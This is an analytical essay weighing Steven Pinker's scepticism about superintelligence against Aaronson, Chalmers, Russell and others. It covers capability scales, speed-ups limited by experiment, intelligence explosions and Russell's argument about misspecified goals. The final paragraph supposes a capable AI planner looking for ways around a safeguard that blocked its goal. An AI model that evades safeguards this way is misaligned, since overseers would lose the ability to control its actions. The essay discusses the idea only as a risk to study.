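The most ambitious attempt at a single scale is by researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, and Google DeepMind. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. No model had taken every test, so they fitted this equation to the scores they had:

score(m, b) = σ(α × (C − D))

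C is the capability of model m, D is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α measures how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

The single number predicts benchmark scores well, accounting on average for 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. It puts GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65, in line with users' experience. Its errors follow a pattern. Anthropic's Claude models do better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models do better than predicted on the image benchmark. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number can capture a model's capabilities, and say they chose one for simplicity.

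The numbers have no natural zero or unit, however. Zero is the difficulty of the WinoGrande benchmark, which the researchers picked for convenience, so it is meaningless to say GPT-5 is 1.66 times as capable as GPT-4. Even the distances between scores depend on the choice of curve. When α is 1, a rise from 50% to 73% on a benchmark counts as one unit, and so does a rise from 88% to 95%. Another S-shaped curve could fit the data about as well and give different distances, though it would leave the models in nearly the same order. The data therefore show which model is ahead much more reliably than they show by how much.

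The choice of scale affects claims about how fast AI is improving. On the scale that Ho and colleagues built, the best models improved linearly, by 0.55 units a year. They also found that capability tracks the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. Each added unit multiplies that length by about 40, so the same improvement multiplies task length by about 7.6 each year. The benchmark scores cannot be used to determine which of the two is the true growth of intelligence.

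Two models with the same capability number can also differ in what they do well. Ho and colleagues report that Greg Burnham ran a principal components analysis on essentially the same data in 2025 and found that two components explain most of the variance in benchmark scores. The first corresponds roughly to their capability number. Burnham called the second "Claudiness", a profile common in Claude models that combines strong programming with weak vision and mathematics. The capability number is still a good predictor of most scores.

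### Strange intelligence

The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel think there is a more basic problem than units. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, they define intelligence much as Pinker does, but add that there are many kinds of goals and environments and no neutral way to weight them. If one formula gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, another equally reasonable formula will give a very different figure. They expect AI to remain "strange", with superhuman skill in some areas, poor performance in others, and occasional mistakes that few people would make.

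Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves say that a single scale loses a great deal of information to the extent that abilities are weakly correlated. Abilities are strongly correlated among language models, so comparing them on a single scale loses only a modest amount of information. There is no such pattern to rely on when comparing a language model with a person, or a person with a bat, so their objection to a single scale holds in those cases.

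They agree with Pinker that intelligence isn't a single scale running from animals through people to machines, but they conclude that general intelligence is a matter of degree, not that it is meaningless. They also argue that one absurd mistake would show that a machine is far below us only if there were such a scale. If intelligence has many dimensions, the mistake shows only a particular weakness, just as an optical illusion doesn't show that people are stupid. Since Pinker rejects the single scale, the silly answers he tends to collect give his argument little support, in their view.

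### Pinker's record on language models

Pinker has used such answers as evidence several times. Alexander overstates when he charges that Pinker seemed at each stage to think further improvement implausible, since Pinker predicted "better and better gadgets" in 2022. Pinker's specific remarks have still aged badly, some in more important ways than others.

In June 2022 the question was whether each larger GPT would avoid the blunders that Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis had found in the one before. Pinker answered "Perhaps, though I doubt it" in the essay that Aaronson published. He thought that vast amounts of text could at best compensate for the lack of a model of the world. One of the blunders, as Alexander recalls, was a failure to say how many trophies are on a table after someone puts down two and then adds another. GPT-4 could count the trophies, and later models solved much harder problems.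 Pinker's doubt was wrong, but this barely weakens the gadget theory, which doesn't cover how much a network can learn from text. The improvement also didn't come from size alone, because developers added training from human feedback and, later, training in step-by-step reasoning.

In the same essay, Pinker remarked that no one was using GPT-3 to answer email or write a legal brief, except to show how well it could fake one. He was describing the present, not predicting, but he exaggerated, because a start-up called OthersideAI was already using GPT-3 to turn notes into emails. More importantly, he argued that the reason was GPT-3's built-in goal, which was to extrapolate text, whereas the point of human language is to express and understand intentions, which the program had no means of representing. This argument applies the gadget theory that a device made for one goal will not serve another.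 With further training, text extrapolators became everyday tools for writing letters and contracts, which counts against the theory. Pinker had half conceded the point by February 2023, when he suggested that people might stop paying expensive lawyers for wills and divorce agreements that a language model could produce.

He said this in a 2023 *Harvard Gazette* interview, "Will ChatGPT supplant us as writers, thinkers?", which is also the source of Alexander's quotation, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". Pinker's sentence continues "but it will improve", and he added that machines would be better than people at retrieving and digesting large amounts of information. Whether he was wrong about exponential improvement depends on the scale used to measure it, as the two versions of Ho and colleagues' trend show. As a sceptic about measuring intelligence, he might have done better to ask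 what was supposed to be growing.

In the same interview he described asking ChatGPT whether Mabel, who was alive at 9 a.m. and at 5 p.m., was alive at noon. It replied that it had no information about noon. Pinker attributed this to its training text, which he said never spelled out that people live for continuous stretches of time. Later models, also trained mostly on text, answer such questions easily, so both the example and the explanation fail. He predicted more carefully that human feedback would make the blunders rarer but never eliminate them, and so far that has held.

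AI's success in mathematics is less of a problem for Pinker than it looks. In June 2022, Aaronson expected people to find out by the end of the decade whether language models could produce original mathematical proofs. Alexander cites the OpenAI model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem as evidence of how far the models have come since they failed to count trophies.

A purpose-built theorem prover could have done the same without challenging the gadget theory, just as chess programs never challenged it. This model is a problem for Pinker because Alexander places it just beyond GPT-6, in a line of models that also translate and write sonnets. However, a computer can check whether a proof is correct, and finding one requires no laboratory. A proof therefore doesn't challenge Pinker's claim that knowledge of the physical world comes only from observation and experiment.

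## Whether superintelligence is impossible, unlikely or only badly defined

If superintelligence is incoherent, as Pinker says, language models will not lead to it, however many successes they have. But in July 2022 he explained "incoherent" with three very different examples: a square circle, a perpetual motion machine and Superman's powers.

### Square circles, perpetual motion and Superman

Bostrom's definition of superintelligence only compares a machine with people, and it doesn't contradict itself the way "square circle" does. "Better than people at nearly everything" makes as much sense as "taller than everyone in the room". All the points on a circle are the same distance from its centre, but a square's corners are further out than the middles of its sides, so we can know that there are no square circles without searching for one.

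A perpetual motion machine is logically possible, but the law of conservation of energy rules it out. To show that superintelligence is impossible in the same way, Pinker would need a comparable law. The closest his essays come is the principle that no physical system knows everything, which leaves open how far a machine could surpass people. Aaronson thought there was probably a lot of room above human intelligence. The width of the birth canal, the need to move about and the supply of energy all limited the size of the human brain, and natural selection did not shape it for algebraic number theory. He saw no reason to think the brain was anywhere near the physical limit. He used "superintelligence" to mean something that surpasses the mathematician John von Neumann in understanding as much as von Neumann surpassed an average person.

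Superman's powers are incoherent in a weaker sense. Anyone can list flight, great strength and X-ray vision, call the list "superpower", and recognise a person who had them all, but Pinker argues that no single physiology produces them. He accepts that people will build machines that fly and machines that see X-rays, each with its own technology, but he thinks the word "superpower" would be useless for understanding them. He settled on this sense when Aaronson pressed him. It is a claim about explanation and doesn't limit what machines can do. A modern air force, for example, can fly, see in the dark and lift tanks, although no single power produces all three abilities.

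Aaronson calls a concept coherent, roughly, if people could recognise an example of it when they saw one. He complained that Pinker had changed his claim about superintelligence. In June he had understood Pinker to deny that anyone could recognise a superintelligence, but in July Pinker wrote that they could. Pinker replied that recognition is a poor test of coherence, since he could equally say that he would recognise a square circle by its four equal sides and its constant distance from the centre. Aaronson conceded that one could call a square circle a coherent concept that logic prevents from existing.

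The complaint is fair to Pinker's June wording, because a meaningless term can't have recognisable instances. It is less fair to his underlying view, since he had denied from the start that a single power underlies intelligence. Peter Gerdes, a commenter on Aaronson's blog, defended that view more carefully. He said people can describe what a superintelligence would accomplish but struggle to say why good processing would make a machine so much more effective than a very smart person. He agreed that "coherent" was the wrong word.

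### A simulated Einstein

Aaronson had no definition of superintelligence to offer in June 2022, and said so. He offered an example instead, which starts from Pinker's own view that thinking is computation:

1. If thinking is computation, a computer could in principle simulate Albert Einstein's brain neuron by neuron, and would say whatever Einstein would have said.
2. A faster computer could run the same simulation 1,000 times faster.
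3. The simulation would then do ten years' thinking in 3.65 days. Given the physics of 1904, it would find special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later.
4. People could add simulations of von Neumann, Jane Austen and others, with thousands of copies of each.
5. This group would quickly become the predominant intellectual force on earth, which is enough to call its members superintelligent.

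The argument is only about what is possible. Nobody has a usable scan of Einstein's brain, and Aaronson doesn't expect AGI to come from copying people. In *The Singularity*, his reply to commentaries on an earlier article, the philosopher David Chalmers defends the first step and gives a rough timetable. He expects scientists to be able to simulate individual brain cells and their connections very well by the end of this century, and allows a second century for the rest of the brain's structure and a third for the body and its surroundings. The second step is less certain, because a sufficiently detailed simulation might run slowly on any computer people can afford. Still, no known law limits thought to the speed of living neurons.

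Pinker first replied that "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein." Einstein was wrong about quantum physics, and in the early 1950s he said that only a world government could prevent humanity from destroying itself. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted to threaten the Soviet Union with nuclear attack unless it submitted to a world government. Pinker argued that a machine that produced such advice in nanoseconds would not obviously be superintelligent.

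This argument works against a single simulated Einstein, who would not beat people in virtually all domains and so would not meet Bostrom's definition. It works less well against Aaronson's whole group, whose members have different strengths. In the comments, Mateus Araújo accused Pinker of moving the goalposts, arguing that nobody requires a superintelligence to be perfect in every field.

### How far speed helps

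Pinker next replied that speed helps little with problems whose difficulty grows exponentially. He argued that the number of possible scientific theories grows exponentially with their complexity, so a search that ran 1,000 times faster would still take far too long to find a correct one.

A calculation shows how strong this point is when the search is blind. Suppose someone writes every possible theory as a string of bits (zeros and ones) and tests the strings from shortest to longest. Each extra bit doubles the number of strings. Since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, a searcher who works 1,000 times faster can cover strings about 10 bits longer in the same time. At one string a second, the slower searcher reaches strings of about 28 bits in ten years, or three and a half characters of ordinary text. The faster searcher reaches about 38 bits, or less than five characters.

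But the same calculation shows that Einstein can't have worked like this, because nobody could write general relativity in four characters. He had ways of going almost directly to the promising theories, and a simulation of his brain would have them too. Aaronson called Pinker's reply a "switcheroo" because the thought experiment had assumed Einstein's talent and then added speed.

Ernest Davis imagined a mediocre scientist of 1910 who rejected relativity, atomic theory and Darwinian evolution, and who then started thinking 1,000 times faster. Davis expected thousands of mediocre papers and no breakthroughs. He also doubted that Einstein was 1,000 times more intelligent than this man, and thought the two might have had similar IQs. He concluded that speed has little to do with genius. He accepted that a sped-up Einstein might have written the great papers of 1905 in a day and finished general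 relativity within a week, but saw no reason to be confident about how much more Einstein would have done.

Davis is right that speed can't replace insight, but his example of a mediocre scientist doesn't answer Aaronson's, which began with insight. His doubt about what Einstein would have done next is stronger. The real Einstein spent much of his last three decades working without success on a unified field theory. If each new discovery took twice as much thought as the one before, even with his shortcuts, 1,000 times as much thinking would yield only about ten more. Aaronson accepted that Einstein might have added little in a thousand years with all of modern knowledge, but he called this a radical position that nobody should assume by default. Neither he nor Davis had evidence about how quickly discoveries would get harder.

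Pinker's strongest reply is about experiments. Particle accelerators, space probes and clinical trials produce data at a rate that the world sets, and the data then guide the search for theories. Suppose, as another illustration, that a project takes ten years, half of it thinking and half experiment. Thinking 1,000 times faster cuts five years to less than two days, but the experiments still take five years, so the project goes only about twice as fast. If e is the share of the original time that goes on experiments, the general formula is:

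speed-up = 1 / (e + (1 − e)/1,000)

The speed-up is 2.0 when e is one half, 9.9 when e is one tenth, and 91 when e is one hundredth. The limit is therefore severe in drug development, where a trial may have to follow patients for years, and almost absent in pure mathematics.

The share is not fixed, either, because a better theorist might need fewer experiments or get more out of old ones. Araújo argued that the theoretical basis for special relativity was in place by 1862, so a fast enough thinker could have had the theory 43 years early. He thought general relativity could also have come then, since mathematicians can develop the geometry it needs without experiments. But to check that the sun bends starlight, astronomers would still have had to photograph stars during an eclipse, as they did in 1919.

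In 2018 Pinker applied the same idea to machines that improve themselves. The adapted chapter in Popular Science quotes the computer scientist Ramez Naam, who imagines an AI that instantly designs a faster microprocessor but then has to manufacture it, in plants that need materials from all over the world and an enormous amount of energy. The need for manufacturing slows progress in hardware, but it slows progress in software much less, since a better program can run on existing chips.

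Aaronson had accepted that experiments limit the speed of science before Pinker raised the point. In his example, a simulated Einstein proposes experiments to human physicists and waits what feels like an extremely long time for the answers. So the two agree that science would not go 1,000 times faster. But if all of science went ten times faster, or even twice as fast, that would still be unlike anything people have experienced, and it would come from a machine that is very far from omniscient.

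### Whether anyone would build it

Later in the July exchange, Pinker made a weaker claim that is easier to defend. He said it is foolish to declare what a technology will never do, but just as foolish to extrapolate from imagination and ignore costs and benefits. His example was the nuclear-powered vacuum cleaner, which he said people predicted in the 1960s and which will almost certainly never arrive. It is physically possible, but it would be formidably difficult to build and hardly worth having. If superintelligence is like that, it is improbable, and calling it incoherent confuses the matter.

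The manufacturer Alex Lewyt really did predict nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners, in 1955, a little earlier than Pinker says. Nobody sells one in 2026, partly because people found a cheaper way to get the benefit. Most French electricity comes from nuclear power stations, so an ordinary plug-in vacuum cleaner in France already runs largely on nuclear energy. Pinker similarly expects a collection of specialised AI tools to supply whatever people wanted from a superintelligence.

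Pinker also pointed to driving, writing in 2018 that people were "still not ready to loose self-driving cars on city streets". In July 2022 he said that AI seemed to be years if not decades from surpassing human drivers, though he admitted he would have expected it sooner. The 2018 remark was broadly right, since Waymo, Google's sister company, was still testing and did not open a fully driverless service to the public until 2020, in the suburbs of Phoenix. By 2022 Aaronson thought the best prototypes were nearly as safe as human drivers, at least as taxis in a city with detailed maps, and he expected regulation and public fear to be the larger obstacles.

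For driverless cars, "years" turned out to be closer than "decades". By spring 2025 Waymo was selling more than 250,000 driverless rides a week in several American cities, and its researchers had reported that its cars had far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. Pinker's other observation about driving has held up better. Waymo succeeded with sensors, maps and testing designed for the purpose, and its cars still can't go everywhere a person can drive. The history supports his view that a single skill can take much longer than engineers expect, but it doesn't support the comparison with the vacuum cleaner, because companies kept paying for development until the cars worked.

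Pinker said in 2018 that, as far as he knew, there were no projects to build an AGI. This was wrong at the time, since DeepMind had been openly pursuing general AI for years. In *Steven Pinker's fake enlightenment*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2019) put the number of AGI projects at 45 or more, including one at Harvard, and quoted the risk researcher Seth Baum, who called Pinker's statement clearly false. Pinker answered several of Torres's other criticisms, but not this one, in a letter to the biologist Jerry Coyne, who published it on the blog Why Evolution Is True. The leading AI companies have since declared AGI their aim.

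Pinker gave the lack of a commercial motive as a reason why there were no projects to build general intelligence. That reason has failed, although the existence of such projects doesn't prove that they will succeed or that the product will be worth its cost. In 2022 he asked what incentive anyone could have for duplicating an entire human, complete with pet ideas and a desire for fame, but nobody needs to duplicate those to sell a machine that does a person's work. In *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell* (2020), a Future of Life Institute podcast episode about what AI might bring, Pinker called the potential benefits stupendous and listed picking fruit, mining coal and lifting elderly people among the jobs to automate. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, added that superhuman AI could make services such as surgery and railway building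 nearly free in countries that now can't afford them.

Many specialised machines may well be cheaper than one general machine for physical work. But for work with text and code, customers already pay for one model that does many jobs, which Pinker thought nobody would have a reason to want.

### Whether the danger depends on omnipotence

Pinker often treats fear of an AI catastrophe as a result of believing in a magical superintelligence. In the podcast he said that much of the discussion would read the same if "superintelligence" were replaced with "magic" or "miracle". If the danger really depended on omnipotence, his argument against omnipotence would rule it out.

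Aaronson supposed, for the sake of argument, that all AIs remain gadgets, each with a fairly narrow goal such as making a hit romantic comedy or proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. He also supposed that, given enough training data, an AI could outperform the best people at any such goal. Humans would then be in an unprecedented position, living in what he called a "giant AI-run preschool or retirement home". He thought this was reason enough to study how to keep such systems within rules. The scenario is consistent with everything Pinker says about how intelligence works, and it doesn't require placing people and machines on a single scale.

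Chalmers had gone further in 2010, when he defended the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which machines design better machines, and so on. Because many researchers doubt that intelligence is one thing, he restated the argument without that assumption, using two capacities he called G and H. People can build G into a machine at a level above their own, and a machine with more G can build successors with proportionately more G. H is a capacity that people care about and that rises when G rises far enough. G might be skill at programming, which in Pinker's terms is a gadget for making better gadgets, and H might be some kind of scientific reasoning.

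Whether an intelligence explosion occurs depends on how much each generation improves on the last. If every generation improves by 10%, G is more than ten times its starting level after 25 generations. If the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, G never rises more than about 21%. The computer scientist Drew McDermott raises a version of this objection, and Chalmers replies that his argument assumes a minimum gain at every step. That answer is logically sound, but the dispute then becomes whether the assumption is true. Thorstad (2022) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the growth assumptions behind such explosions are implausible. This objection is more serious than Pinker's because it applies whatever intelligence turns out to be.

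The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that any measure of intelligence people devise will be centred on humans. Chalmers replied that such a measure would at least capture something people care about, so an explosion in it would still matter enormously.

In 2018 Torres wrote a long critique of a few pages of *Enlightenment Now*, and summarised it the next year. Torres complained that Pinker had attacked a position that serious researchers don't hold, and said that they worry about keeping control of algorithms that are smarter than people, not about a robot uprising. Torres also objected that Pinker had listed Stuart Russell among the experts who doubt the danger, and Russell confirmed by email that this was incorrect. In his letter to Coyne, Pinker defended the listing by saying that the article he had cited gives reasons for optimism. That is a weak defence, since a person can think that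 a danger is real and that people will manage it.

In the podcast, Russell agreed with Pinker that there is no single continuum of intelligence, but said that there doesn't have to be one. He pointed out that chimpanzees have better short-term memory for digits than people do, yet this gives them little chance against humans. He then described generality without using a common scale. In the board game Go, where machines are already far ahead, a player sees the whole board, knows all the rules, and chooses among a couple of hundred moves for a couple of hundred turns. In the world, much is hidden and people have to learn the rules as they go. A person has about 600 muscles and could in principle use each about ten times a second, which is 6,000 elementary actions a second and nearly 200 billion a year. AI researchers try to relax Go's restrictions one at a time while keeping the quality of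 the decisions. If they could relax them all, they would have a machine that plans better than a general or a chief executive. Russell called this conceivable but did not claim that it was near.

Russell thought such a machine would be dangerous if its goals left out something people care about. Pinker answered that the familiar stories, in which a machine floods a town to control a water level or turns people into paperclips, are self-refuting. He argued that they depend on designers stupid enough to give a powerful system one crude goal, and a machine stupid enough to pursue it regardless. Even a car is designed to meet more than one goal, with brakes and a muffler as well as an engine.

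Russell replied that the number of goals makes no difference, because any list of goals amounts to a ranking of possible futures, and people will always leave things off the list. For example, if a planner divides a river's water between farms and the riverbed, and its goals include crops, costs and jobs but not fish, it will leave the riverbed dry whenever another litre helps the crops. An ordinary spreadsheet could produce this result, but more capable planners are more dangerous because they find options that their designers never thought to forbid.

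Pinker's best answer was that engineers test a system before they give it control of anything. Russell was doubtful, and reminded him that Intel ran billions of test calculations on its Pentium chip and still missed an arithmetic fault. But Russell didn't think it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity either, because he expected early warnings and strong restrictions. The two disagreed less about the outcome than about whether people must discuss unlikely disasters in order to prevent them.

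In the June 2022 exchange, Pinker said he would worry instead that a system designed to replace workers may cause mass unemployment, that one that sorts people may sort them unfairly, and that one designed to fool people may help criminals. He expected each danger to need its own combination of policies and patches, much as falls, fires and drownings do. He doubted that an abstract theory of AI safety would help with any of these AI dangers.

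This is sensible advice about systems with one purpose. A bank can test a loan program for bias without a theory of superintelligence. The advice is less adequate for a model that can assess a loan, write a fraudulent email and do an accountant's job, because all three dangers come from the same system and a patch for one use may do nothing about the next. A capable planner might also look for ways around a safeguard that blocked its goal, which isn't a problem when handrails are used to prevent falls or smoke alarms to warn of fires.
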